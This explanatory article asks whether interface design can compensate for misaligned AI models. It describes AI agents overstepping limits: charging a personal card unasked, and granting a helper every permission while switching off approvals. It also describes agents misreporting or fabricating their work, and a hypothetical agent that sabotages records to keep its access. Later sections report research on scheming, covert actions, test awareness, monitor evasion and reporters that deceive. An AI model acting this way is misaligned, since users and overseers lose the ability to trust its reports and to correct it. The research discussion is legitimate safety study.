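# Can a well-designed interface make up for a misaligned or opaque AI model?

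## What it means to align an AI system through its interface

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence system to do what people intend, without side effects they would object to. Much of the technical work concerns the model, the trained neural network at the core of the system. Developers train it on examples of good conduct, test its behaviour and study its internal workings. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, point out that alignment also happens while people use the system. A user who gives an AI a task, watches it work, corrects it and checks the result is bringing its behaviour into line with a goal, and how well this works depends heavily on the product's design.

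Researchers disagree about how far that second route reaches. Some hold that people align an AI system largely while using it. Others argue that watching and checking fail when the model misreports its work or pursues its own goals, so developers have to align the model first. Still others treat the human and the AI as one system and judge it by its results.

### Models, systems and interfaces

Neither law nor research has a settled distinction between an AI model and an AI system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents before proposing one in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They define a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) and an architecture (the plan by which the network combines them). A system is the model plus other components, including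 an interface for inputs and outputs. The chat window, the button that stops a task and the log of past actions are therefore outside the model. Developers often call everything built around a model in a product (the prompts, memory, tools and user interface) its scaffold. An agent is a system whose scaffold lets the model act over many steps, for instance by editing files or a database.

Interface-level alignment means bringing an AI's behaviour into line with a user's goals without changing the model's weights, by letting the user state goals, see and steer the process, and check results. Model-level alignment means shaping or verifying the model's own dispositions through training, testing and the study of its internals. The interface-level approach relies on the fact that parts outside the model can change its output, though they can also change it for the worse. Sun and colleagues describe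 a Chinese court case over an app called AlienChat, in which the court blamed the app's developers, not the underlying model, for obscene output because it found that system-level components had elicited the behaviour.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, show that research programmes use "misaligned" in different ways. Some researchers call a model misaligned whenever its output falls short of the best possible output, so an invented citation counts. Others reserve the word for systems that optimise for undesirable effects in the real world and may have reason to hide their objective until nobody can interfere. A third usage concerns harm to society at large. Jha and colleagues find that the disagreement reflects different fears, some about harm from incompetence and others about harm from competence directed at the wrong goals. The dispute over interfaces is about the latter,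 so the second, narrower sense is the useful one here. In that sense, a model is misaligned if it is disposed to act against what its users or developers intend even when it understands their intentions, not if it merely makes mistakes such as getting a date wrong.

A model is opaque if nobody can tell from its output what computation it actually performs. Even a perfectly aligned model can be opaque, so opacity is a separate defect from misalignment. Having both defects is worst, because users cannot tell by looking whether an opaque model is misaligned.

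### Norman's two gulfs

Interface researchers had a vocabulary for the distance between people and machines long before language models. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1986) began *Cognitive Engineering* with the example of bath taps. The bather cares about the water's temperature and total flow, but the taps control the rates of hot and cold water. Total flow is the sum of the two rates and temperature depends on their ratio, so making the bath hotter at the same flow means turning both taps. With two separate spouts, it is also hard to tell whether the adjustment worked.

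Norman identified two gulfs from such cases. The gulf of execution runs from a person's goals to the actions a system accepts, and the gulf of evaluation runs from the state of the system to a judgement of whether the goal has been met. He credited the image of a gulf to his colleagues Jim Hollan and Ed Hutchins. Norman (2013) puts the idea more plainly in *The Design of Everyday Things*, where he writes that people try to figure out how a thing operates and then what happened.

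The gulf of evaluation can stay wide even when the display contains all the information. In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) describe an operator who wants to control how fast water rises in a tank. If the gauge shows only the current level, the operator has to watch it for a while and calculate the rate. A gauge that shows the rate removes that work.

Norman held that either gulf can be narrowed only by moving the system closer to the user or by moving the user closer to the system through training and experience. Both depend on the user's picture of the machine. Users do not have access to the designer's conception, so they build their own from what Norman called the system image, which includes the knobs, displays, manual, error messages and any other text the machine produces. Norman's refrigerator had a bad system image. Its two controls, labelled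 "freezer" and "fresh food", interacted with each other, and the instructions told the owner to wait 24 hours after each change. Norman suspected that both controls worked through a single thermostat and a single cooling unit, and he thought a good description of the mechanism would probably have made the refrigerator workable.

That cure depends on somebody knowing the mechanism and on the designer controlling the system image. Both conditions are in doubt for an AI agent. Nobody can yet fully describe what a large neural network computes, and when an agent writes its own progress notes and closing summary, the model itself produces much of the system image.

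### From operations to outcomes

In Norman's account, the user chooses operations, such as deleting a word or opening a page. With generative AI, the user describes an outcome and the system chooses the operations. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) describes older programs that also inferred a user's intentions and acted on them, but only when they fitted a library of plans, a demonstrated procedure or a predefined set of actions. Current systems accept nearly anything a person can put into words.

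In *Interactive AI Alignment* (2025, first version 2023), Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and Harvard ask how this change affects the two gulfs. They argue that the user and the AI now have three things to agree on, and illustrate them with a person who types "Write a TODO app" into a coding assistant.

Specification alignment is agreement on what the AI is to do. When a user requests an app without specifying the programming language, platform or features, the assistant can reply with a fuller description, such as a JavaScript and HTML app in which users can add and delete items. The user confirms or corrects this description, and they continue until the user is reasonably certain that the system has understood. The user may also have to adjust to the system, for example when the assistant warns that it cannot write in a language missing from its training. For a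 short piece of code, they may reach agreement after the work is done, because it is often quicker to generate something and amend it. But when actions are costly, dangerous or irreversible, Terry and colleagues want the user to be able to confirm the specification beforehand.

Process alignment means that the user and the AI agree on how the AI will do the task. For example, a coding assistant states which libraries and coding style it will use, and the user can object. This requires that the user can both see and control the process. When the actual process is too hard to control, a designer can offer a surrogate process, which is a simplified, editable account of what the AI did. One example is plain-language pseudocode that the system turns back into code.

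Evaluation alignment means helping the user verify and understand what the AI produced. The assistant might run the finished app in a sandbox, a closed test environment, so the user can try adding and deleting items, and it might add comments to the code. Terry and colleagues treat verification and comprehension as separate levels. Seeing that the app works is much easier than understanding why it works.

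Each kind of agreement has its own gulf. The specification gulf derives from Norman's gulf of execution, and the validation gulf, which the user crosses to verify and understand the output, derives from his gulf of evaluation. The process gulf relates to both, because people examine a process partly to control it and partly to check the result.

### What the framework leaves open

Early in the paper, Terry and colleagues restrict themselves to end users who work directly with an AI towards a specific goal. They therefore limit their coverage of AI safety, specification gaming (where a system satisfies the letter of its objective but misses the point) and malicious or deceptive AI, all of which they call "otherwise critical topics". This is an ordinary and fair choice of scope, but it leaves a gap around the problem that critics of interface-level alignment raise. Specification alignment is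 complete once the user can be reasonably sure that the system has interpreted the request correctly, but a misaligned model can interpret a request correctly and then do something else.

Near the end, Terry and colleagues concede that each of their three gulfs "may be theoretically impossible to fully bridge" for sufficiently advanced AI. Norman, by contrast, meant his gulfs to be ones that good design could deal with. A very general system may have so many uses, some of them unforeseen, that it cannot tell the user everything it can do. Machine learning experts cannot interpret how modern networks operate, and even explaining how a one-layer network learns modular arithmetic took researchers considerable effort. Experts can also struggle to validate results. Twelve referees spent four years checking a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, a problem about packing spheres, and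 concluded that they could not certify it.

These examples do not prove impossibility, so the word "may" is appropriate. The authors also point out that users often don't need to understand a network's low-level workings to have meaningful control over it, much as a driver doesn't need to understand thermodynamics. But they do not claim that an interface can close the gaps by itself. They name two strategies, better models and better interaction design, and show how both can address the same gulf. Early language models were poor at following instructions. Developers improved them through instruction tuning, which is further training aimed at that skill, while designers built systems that ask clarifying questions before they start. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) likewise calls for making models both easier for users to guide and better at understanding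 users.

### Twenty wrong appointments

An invented example shows where the two strategies differ. A clinic asks an agent to move 10,000 appointment records from its old booking system to a new one. After an hour, the agent reports that it has finished, but 20 of the records are wrong.

That is an error rate of 0.2 per cent, and spot checks are bad at finding errors that rare. If the clinic's manager compares 100 random records with the originals, she has about an 18 per cent chance of finding any of the twenty errors. She would need to check nearly 1,400 for a 95 per cent chance. So what she learns depends mostly on what the system shows her, which varies with the cause of the error.

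Suppose first that the agent misunderstood the goal. The manager asked it to keep all appointment times as they were. Twenty of the appointments are telephone consultations with patients abroad, which the old system listed in the patient's local time. She wanted the calls to take place at the same moment as before, but the agent kept the listed numbers unchanged. Its summary and log are accurate, and a comparison of the old and new records shows no difference. The problem would have surfaced only if the agent had asked a question beforehand or presented a plan that mentioned time zones. People do leave out such details. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), three participants struggled to turn their goals into concrete instructions and usually began with broad requests that left out assumptions and constraints. Participants were also often unsure what to check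 afterwards.

Now suppose the agent understands the task but makes an honest error. A former receptionist typed twenty dates with the month first, and the agent's conversion script reads them with the day first, so 4 March becomes 3 April. The manager sees a report that 10,000 records were moved, which is consistent with the information the agent has. Here comparing the old and new records does help, if somebody reads the original entries by the right convention. The form of the display matters as much as it did for the water tank, because the mistake is hard to find in two tables of 10,000 rows but easy to see in a list of the twenty dates that changed.

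In the third version of the example, the agent misreports its work. The new system rejects twenty records because they lack a telephone number, so the agent makes up numbers to get them through. Its summary states that it transferred all the records and checked them against the originals, but it never ran that check. Whether or not the false statement is deliberate, the manager sees the same screen, and it is more reassuring than the one that followed the honest error. She could find out what happened from the recorded evidence, which is information that software outside the model captures, such as file differences and tool logs. The log shows twenty rejections and no comparison with the originals. But she would have to open it and know that, unlike the summary, it was not written by the agent. It is unclear how many users know the difference. The review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) found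 no validated scale that covers the skills people need to supervise agents, including the ability to distinguish an agent's claim that it finished a task from independent evidence that it did.

In the last version, the agent pursues its own goals. For example, training might have left it disposed to keep its access to the clinic's systems. It corrupts twenty records so that the clinic will need it for repairs, choosing appointments many months away because nobody will look at them soon. A real motive might be less dramatic or harder to identify, but the errors are no longer random. The manager sees a sensible plan, a tidy summary and a sample of 100 verified records, all correct because the agent picked the sample. The log may still contain the twenty edits, but they can look like routine conversions, and an agent that knows about the log has a reason to act where its actions aren't logged.

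How often current models behave like this is an empirical question, but researchers now take the possibility seriously. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists among its priorities evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide its misalignment. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release carried by AAP, reports that hallucinations have become less common, while some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

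In all four versions, the manager first sees a message that the job is done, and in all four a better interface could help her. A yes-or-no answer to whether interfaces can make up for the model is therefore less useful than knowing which failures an interface can offset, and by how much. For the clinic, this can be measured by how many of the twenty records somebody corrects before a patient misses an appointment, and how many hours staff spend finding them.

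## The case for the interface as a central means of alignment

The clinic manager whose telephone appointments went wrong had not withheld anything about time zones. The question simply hadn't occurred to her. Researchers who regard use as a central place for alignment think her situation is normal, and they argue roughly as follows:

1. When people give an AI a task, their intentions are incomplete.
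2. They discover much of what they want by seeing what the system produces.
3. Training happens before use, so it cannot contain a goal that does not exist yet.
4. Some of the work of aligning the system with its user therefore has to happen during use.

Long and Chilton (2026), computer scientists at Columbia University, give a recent version of this argument in *SPEAR*. Theirs is a position paper without an experiment. They write that human intentions are rarely complete or stable in advance, and that users may not know exactly what they want until they see some output. Developers therefore cannot put all of alignment into a model's weights before release.

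### Goals that form during use

Inexperience could explain some of this, but experts have much the same trouble. *Conversations in Space* (2026) summarises earlier work in which non-experts improvised their prompts, struggled to say precisely what they wanted and had no systematic way to judge the output. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which looks at experts using AI for mathematical discovery, reports that they typically don't know how to describe their objective fully before they start, so they experiment. They also redefine the problem as they learn how the system behaves, including its tendency to reward-hack, or earn a high score in a way that defeats the purpose. Seeing how it did so can show a mathematician which condition she forgot to state.

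*DiscoverLLM* (2026) puts the idea into mathematical form. Let $I_t$ be the set of requirements and constraints that the user has in mind at turn $t$ of a conversation. The set grows as the conversation goes on:

$$I_0 \subseteq I_1 \subseteq \dots \subseteq I_T$$

A further set, $\mathcal{R}(I_t)$, contains refinements the user has not formed but could adopt if they came up in the conversation. She can only ask for what is already in $I_t$. If the assistant's reply brings up nothing in $\mathcal{R}(I_t)$, her intent stays the same.

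*Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a blind or low-vision shopper asked an agent to buy the cheapest sparkling water available. Several brands or flavours cost the same, and some had better ratings, but the agent picked one without mentioning the others, so flavour remained in $\mathcal{R}(I_0)$.

The formula is a simplification because it lets a user add requirements but never drop one. Designers in *DesignerlyLoop* (2025) could inspect and rearrange a model's reasoning steps, and they said their intent changed more through reorganisation than through small additions. If people also abandon goals, even a complete and correct specification can go out of date partway through a task, which strengthens the case for alignment during use.

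The shopper's case also shows that "a goal that does not exist yet" covers two situations. She may have preferred lime for years and had no reason to say so, and a system with access to her old orders could guess that. Or she may have no opinion until she hears the ratings. Training data would not contain her preference in either situation, but a better-informed model could help only if she already had one.

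Local rules raise a similar difficulty. In *Scopes of Alignment*, Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) distinguish general norms, such as not stealing, from rules that apply only in a particular setting, such as a company's requirement that employees get a manager's approval before booking air tickets. Developers can train general norms into a model in advance, but they argue that alignment with local rules has to happen at inference time, while the model is running. One technique they suggest loads small sets of fine-tuned parameters as the context requires. This is no longer interface-level alignment, because it changes the model's weights.

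So the four-step argument shows that some alignment has to happen during use, but not that the interface has to do it. Developers can't train a model on this shopper's choice of flavour, but they can train it to ask which one the shopper wants. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) treats handling such gaps as an ability of the agent. Its benchmark, Drift-Bench++, tests whether agents can work out what a user means when communication is imperfect, and adapt when the goal changes.

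Such an ability is hard to score. The position paper *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines task alignment as the similarity between the specification the user intends and the one the agent infers. It suggests that human annotators could supply the intended specification. But if the user's goal is still forming, there is no finished specification for them to write down. The paper does say that user and agent must revise their understanding as the task unfolds, though its formula has no term for this revision.

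### A flight on the wrong card

Long and Chilton keep specification, process and evaluation alignment from Terry and colleagues and add adaptation and recalibration. Adaptation concerns what an agent should carry forward from past sessions, and recalibration concerns how people adjust their trust and habits to the agent. The five initials spell SPEAR. The paper's examples are invented and together describe a single business trip.

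A user at Columbia asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight to a conference near Washington. The agent proposes flying from LaGuardia for under $400, leaving between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. The user replies that JFK is fine if it saves at least $100. Up to this point, the exchange has specified the task well. The agent then finds that the company's payment account has expired. Without asking, it charges the user's personal card, which is saved on the booking page, and reports that the flight is booked.

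The flight is booked, so the agent would pass a test of task completion. A more careful specification might have ruled out the personal card, but only if somebody had anticipated an expired account. Long and Chilton class the case as a failure of process alignment because the agent treated permission to book the flight as permission to decide how to pay for it. They hold that whether an agent acts, asks, defers or pauses should depend on what the user has authorised as well as on how uncertain the task is. The distinction matters here because the agent may be quite certain that the card will work.

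Evaluation alignment would call for a more useful closing message. Long and Chilton suggest comparing the result with the user's conditions, for instance by giving the price and noting that the flight lands 30 minutes after the requested deadline. The message should also offer a way to act, such as a button for finding an earlier flight. Similarly, it would name the card used for payment, ideally with software copying this from the booking site's receipt so that it appears even if the agent leaves it out.

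Suppose the user does learn of the problem and allows the card for this one trip, intending to claim the money back. If the agent proposes the same card next time and she keeps accepting it for convenience, she ends up routinely advancing money to her employer. Under Long and Chilton's adaptation principle, once the company account works again, the agent should ask whether she would like to switch back.

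After several smooth bookings, she may also start to read only the summary, or tell the agent to book anything under $400 without asking. Long and Chilton do not count such changes by themselves as better alignment. Under recalibration, they ask whether her trust matches what the agent can and does do. Here it wouldn't, and she would miss the next substitution if she read only the summary.

### Adaptation on both sides

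Long and Chilton take the idea of mutual adaptation partly from *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), in which Shen, Knearem and colleagues reviewed 411 papers on human-computer interaction, language processing and machine learning, selected from 34,213 published between January 2019 and January 2024. Shen and colleagues concluded that existing research largely overlooks long-term change and the importance of interaction. This research tends to treat alignment as a one-way process in which developers find out what people want and make the system match.

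Shen and colleagues describe alignment in two directions. Aligning AI to humans means working out which values matter, how people can specify them and how developers can build them into a system. Aligning humans to AI means asking how people learn to understand and question AI, and how individuals and societies change their behaviour in response to it. Their framework is also broader than the booking example because it covers the values of everyone an AI system affects, not only one user's task.

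Shen and colleagues think the one-way view falls short because of two findings from the literature. In one study, explanations that developers and researchers had considered effective did not help people detect AI errors in realistic use. In another, AI assistance changed how writers saw their writing and how they worked, which created new requirements for the next generation of writing assistants. Releasing a system may therefore change the preferences that developers measured beforehand. Shen and colleagues also found that researchers had done comparatively little work on customising AI interactively, and much less evaluation with people than automatic evaluation.

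### Editable steps in a spreadsheet

Whether an interface can supply what training leaves out is partly an empirical question, and the answer depends on how developed the user's goal is. According to *How Systems Treat Intent*, designers mostly offer candidates when the user has no settled goal, help break the goal down when it is broad, and check or repair the request when the user knows what she wants but expresses it badly.

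*What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) tested an interface for people who know what they want but struggle to express it. The interface is an Excel add-in built around Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. The user types a request in English, Codex turns it into a short Python program, and the add-in runs it and shows the result but not the code. The add-in then translates the code back into numbered English steps, which the user can edit and resubmit.

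In their worked example, a journalist has a table of astronauts with each one's hours in space and a comma-separated list of missions. She asks for the average mission length, and some cells come back empty. The steps show that the program divides the hours by the number of times "STS" occurs in the list, which leaves a cell empty when none of an astronaut's missions have those letters in their names. She changes the step to count the commas and add one, and the column fills correctly.

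Liu and colleagues derived these steps from the code with conventional program analysis instead of having Codex write them, so the model cannot misdescribe what its program does. The translation was still imperfect. When they fed the steps back into Codex, the new program gave the same output as the original about 85 per cent of the time.

In the experiment, 12 people used this add-in and 12 used a version that gave general advice on writing requests, such as breaking the task into steps and stating the type of output. All 24 completed all three tasks. Those with the editable steps took about 33 minutes on average and the others about 28, but the difference was not statistically significant. The number of attempts and the ratings of workload and usability did not differ significantly either.

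The groups did differ in how they recovered from errors. Participants who saw the steps were more likely to recognise a partly correct answer and build on it. They moved on to a next step 19 times, compared with 7 in the other group. One participant, asked to count the Super Bowls won by New Orleans, saw immediately that the program was using the host city instead of the winner. This evidence is weaker than the timings because the two researchers who classified the repairs initially agreed on only 57 per cent of them and settled the rest by discussion. The tables also had only 20 to 30 rows, so participants could often spot a wrong result by eye. Seeing the steps should help more with 10,000 rows, but the study did not test that.

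Seven of the 12 participants who saw the steps also adapted, picking up the system's vocabulary and style. One described learning "what it wants me to say", a phrase used in the paper's title.

### An agent that stops to ask

Liu and colleagues assumed that the user already had a well-formed intent, but the sparkling-water shopper did not, and she couldn't correct a choice she didn't know existed. Peng and colleagues first measured how common her situation was. Four blind or low-vision people spent a week using a browser agent for their own tasks, such as shopping and scheduling. The agent reported 484 tasks as complete, but the researchers judged only 189 correct. In 182 of the others, the user had left something out or several options fitted the request. The remaining 113 were execution failures. In follow-up interviews, the researchers found that in 95 per cent of the situations where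 the agent had acted without asking for clarification, participants had never realised they had a choice.

Morae, the agent they then built, runs on GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, without any extra training. At each step, it prompts the model to generate and answer questions about the user's command and the current web page, such as whether several items meet the criteria or a required detail is missing. If any answer is yes, Morae keeps looking until it has enough information for an informed choice, then stops and builds a small, screen-reader-accessible form that lists the options.

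Peng and colleagues compared this procedure with others on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which required a pause. In that half, the agent succeeded only if it paused at exactly the step the researchers had marked. OpenAI had trained Operator, its web agent, specifically for this kind of work. The simple instruction in the table was a prompt for GPT-4o to pause whenever the user's preference was unclear, with three examples.

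| Method | Pause required | No pause required | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a simple instruction to pause | 18.0% | 33.1% | 25.5% |
| OpenAI Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 55.2% |

The first and last rows use the same model weights, so the difference comes from the scaffold. The scaffold lifted a general model above a specially trained agent on tasks where the user had a decision to make, but it lowered the success rate on tasks that needed no decision. About two in five of Morae's pauses came at the wrong point, and it missed roughly three in ten of the pauses it should have made. Peng and colleagues had developed the pause rules on other tasks from the same four people, so we can't tell from this test how well the rules work for other users.

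In a second study, ten new blind or low-vision users tried all three agents on shopping, calendar and document tasks. The comparison agent here was the one from the field study, without Morae's additions. Participants made an average of 4.0 choices that matched their preferences with Morae, 3.0 with Operator and 1.9 with the unmodified agent. They also completed more tasks with Morae, but spent 129 seconds on each, compared with 87 with Operator and 56 with the unmodified agent. One participant said fewer interruptions would be fine and asked for a setting to control them.

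Long and Chilton cite Morae as an example of an interface that supports user control. But Morae pauses when a choice is ambiguous, and that rule might not have stopped their travel agent, since how to pay may not be ambiguous when only one saved card works. Peng and colleagues propose that future versions pause more readily on payment pages than at routine steps such as scrolling.

### Necessary, lasting or sufficient

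All of these researchers make the modest claim that alignment needs good interfaces however well developers train the model. Terry and colleagues set model training aside only to limit their scope. Shen and colleagues ask for equal emphasis on both directions of their framework. Long and Chilton call the model-centred framing "necessary, but increasingly insufficient", which grants that training has to happen and perhaps has to come first. The agreement is not fully independent, because Shen's review shares two authors with the Terry paper, two with Morae and one with the Wang paper.

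Wang and colleagues also write that human-centred interaction "is not a temporary workaround for immature models", because as agents get better at coding, the bottleneck becomes whether people can communicate with them, check their work and direct them. If they are right, better models will not make interfaces redundant. But they assume that the models are capable, so their argument gives no reason to think that a good interface could substitute for a capable model.

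None of these papers outright defends the strong claim that an interface can make up for a bad model. The boldest wording is Gilbert's 2024 quip, quoted by Varshney and colleagues, that the sensible kind of alignment "is just human-centered computing". Shen and colleagues come closer in substance when they write that a two-way approach empowers people to identify risky AI intentions and prohibit the resulting behaviour in deployed systems. That would require users to recognise an intention, which is much harder than noticing an empty cell in a spreadsheet.

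The two experiments support the strong claim only where "bad" means less capable. Morae's scaffold made up for GPT-4o's tendency to choose for the user, and the editable steps in the spreadsheet study helped people find unintended errors in Codex's programs. Neither study involved a model that works against its user. Morae relies on GPT-4o to report whether the user still has a choice to make, so a misaligned model could hide an option by reporting that she doesn't. The editable steps would be harder to falsify, since separate software derives them from the code that runs. But that software could describe only a limited set of Python operations, and users would still have to recognise a harmful step.

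## The case that the model itself must be aligned first

Morae depends on honest answers from GPT-4o. Many alignment researchers see this kind of dependence as a general weakness of interface-level alignment, because an interface cannot do much unless the model cooperates. A commenter on a 2024 blog post by the computer scientist Jessica Hullman made this point with a hypothetical example. In it, a powerful system contains a component whose goal conflicts with human goals, and the system is clever enough to manipulate people to achieve it. The commenter welcomed work on interfaces but could not see how a better one would address that problem.

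### What the model is trying to do

This view's usual definition of alignment comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. This definition, now called intent alignment, concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. For example, a human assistant who buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them is aligned even if she prefers oranges. Telling him about the oranges would improve his work without making him more aligned.

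By this definition, at least two of the clinic's four agents are aligned. The agent that kept the local times and the agent that misread the dates were both trying to do what the manager wanted, so they would have used any help an interface gave them. The agent that corrupts records to keep its access already understands the request, so stating it more clearly would not help. The agent that made up telephone numbers is harder to classify, because it may have been trying and failing to do what she wanted, or not trying at all.

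Christiano also expects an aligned AI to decide sensibly when to ask, weighing how much the choice matters to the person, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. Morae's designers supplied some of that judgement from outside the model, with prompts.

Christiano admits that the definition is "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a neural network, and a developer can't simply infer a model's motives from its training objective. Evolution, for example, optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but people don't generally aim to maximise it. Christiano finds "what H wants", where H is the person, even more problematic than "trying". Interface researchers could help clarify this part, since they study how people form goals.

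### Two reporters that give the same answers

One argument for aligning the model first is that no display can separate two models that look alike on it. Let $Q$ be everything a user can look at or ask through an interface, and let $D_A(q)$ and $D_B(q)$ be what she sees with model $A$ or model $B$ behind it. If

$$D_A(q) = D_B(q) \quad \text{for every } q \in Q,$$

then any verdict she bases on the display is the same for both. This holds even if $A$ leaves the clinic's records intact and $B$ corrupts some of them where she cannot look. The logic is hard to fault, but the premise may be false. A designer can enlarge $Q$ with more logs, more sensors or questions to the model itself, until the two models no longer look the same.

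*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores the limits of that remedy through a thought experiment. An AI operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A predictor takes camera footage and a proposed plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and the footage would still appear to show a safe diamond if a plan had replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera.

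A predictor that correctly forecasts faked footage must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. An obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses that state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers would train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones.

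Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and might answer that a robber has it. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the footage. Both are right on the easy cases, so they receive the same loss, the error score that training minimises. They differ when a plan fools people, which is when the owner needs the reporter. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies those mistakes.

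Christiano and colleagues try to repair the training data and find a counterexample to each repair. Suppose the camera has 100 software weaknesses. A trusted person secretly exploits one and labels the case truthfully, while an onlooker who thinks of only three others sees nothing wrong. Training on this case would penalise a reporter that answers as the onlooker would, but not one that simulates a more thorough person who checks all 100. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that people don't know.

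They next give people AI assistants, which they generously assume to be honest. The assistants might still fail to teach people everything the predictor has learned, because finding an explanation can take far more computation than learning to predict. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers another idea, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A human simulator can earn that reward too, by using the state as a random seed to choose among the possible worlds that fit the footage.

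These counterexamples only have to be possible, because Christiano and colleagues treat a strategy as defeated once they can describe one coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely. They find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor already models the scene. Their counterexamples therefore show that the strategies aren't guaranteed to work, without showing that a real model would behave like the human simulator. They also think it sensible to install many independent sensors, though they don't want to rely on them. For today's products, enlarging $Q$ is still worthwhile as long as the agent cannot foresee or alter everything in it.

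The argument also applies to much model training, because developers who judge a reporter only by its answers are in the same position as the user. They need either training that favours the direct translator even when both reporters score the same, or a way to inspect the computation itself. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, report that many researchers think behavioural evidence is not enough for the safety guarantees that more autonomous systems need. Interpretability research, which studies a model's intermediate computations, is partly a response to that doubt.

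### What approval rewards

Developers commonly fine-tune language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators choose the output they prefer from several, and a statistical model turns their choices into a reward used to train the language model. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say the method is appealing because, for complex language tasks, people can recognize a good output more easily than they can write one.

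Hullman mentions the Bradley–Terry–Luce model as one way to turn choices into rewards. For two outputs $a$ and $b$, it sets the probability that an annotator prefers $a$ to

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}},$$

where $r$ is the reward. Suppose annotators compare two reports on the clinic's records. One honestly states that the new system rejected twenty records. The other falsely claims that the agent moved and checked them all. If 30 per cent of annotators open the log and reject the false report, while the other 70 per cent prefer it because it looks complete, the false report earns a reward higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. In this simple case, honesty pays only if more than half of the annotators check.

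The selection argument is that training on approval rewards whatever passes the approvers' checks, even if the model starts with no intent to deceive. The SmartVault's search has no such intent either, but it would choose a plan that tampers with the camera if the resulting footage scored well. Selection also worsens the problem of identical displays, because it favours a model that looks good over one that reports its failures.

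### Actions nobody watches

Even a user who could recognise every bad action would have to be looking when it happened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its flagship model, describes a test using 54,218 past tasks from the company's own use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra generated a new final turn for each task, with another AI simulating the tools. A monitoring model flagged 34 of the results, about one in 1,600, for serious misalignment, which OpenAI defines as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. Someone who reviewed 100 of the results at random would have about a 6 per cent chance of seeing a flagged one.

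In one flagged case, a user asked for a helper that would run every hour, repair failing code checks, and merge the fixes under certain conditions. Astra gave the helper every available permission across its chat, source-control and task-management connections, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it. A user relying on approval requests to supervise the helper would have received none.

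This argument is weaker because monitoring need not depend on users. OpenAI now runs automated monitoring on all of Astra's tool use, including when outside customers use the model. The monitor checks Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts. But OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessors' did, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. The company regards the model's own alignment as the main protection and writes that "there is no substitute for this", though this is a judgement about what to rely on most rather than a measured result.

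### Tests for hidden misalignment

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied what they call scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. They could not observe an agenda directly, so they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports such actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

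They then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules before acting. The rules forbid covert action and strategic deception and require the model to report violations. Different researchers independently built 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, to test whether the training carried over to new situations. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

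OpenAI points out that the thirtyfold drop in covert actions may mean the training removed scheming or taught the model to conceal it better, and that "both outcomes look the same from the outside". The researchers also had some evidence for another explanation, that the model acted covertly less often because it thought it was being tested. Covert actions became more common when they edited that idea out of the model's chain of thought, and rarer when they added it. Awareness of being tested also increased after the anti-scheming training, and after ordinary reinforcement learning aimed at capability.

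Later results for GPT-5 were less clear. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the model showed awareness of an alignment test in 14 per cent of samples. It took fewer covert actions in environments where it showed more awareness, but there was no consistent link within individual environments. Apollo so stopped treating the overall correlation as clear evidence that GPT-5 behaves better because it notices the test, but still could not rule out that it behaves worse elsewhere.

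Apollo also spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It falsified none in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 51 per cent at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. The news outlet Transformer adds that Astra may have been aware of being tested more often than these figures show, because it puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models.

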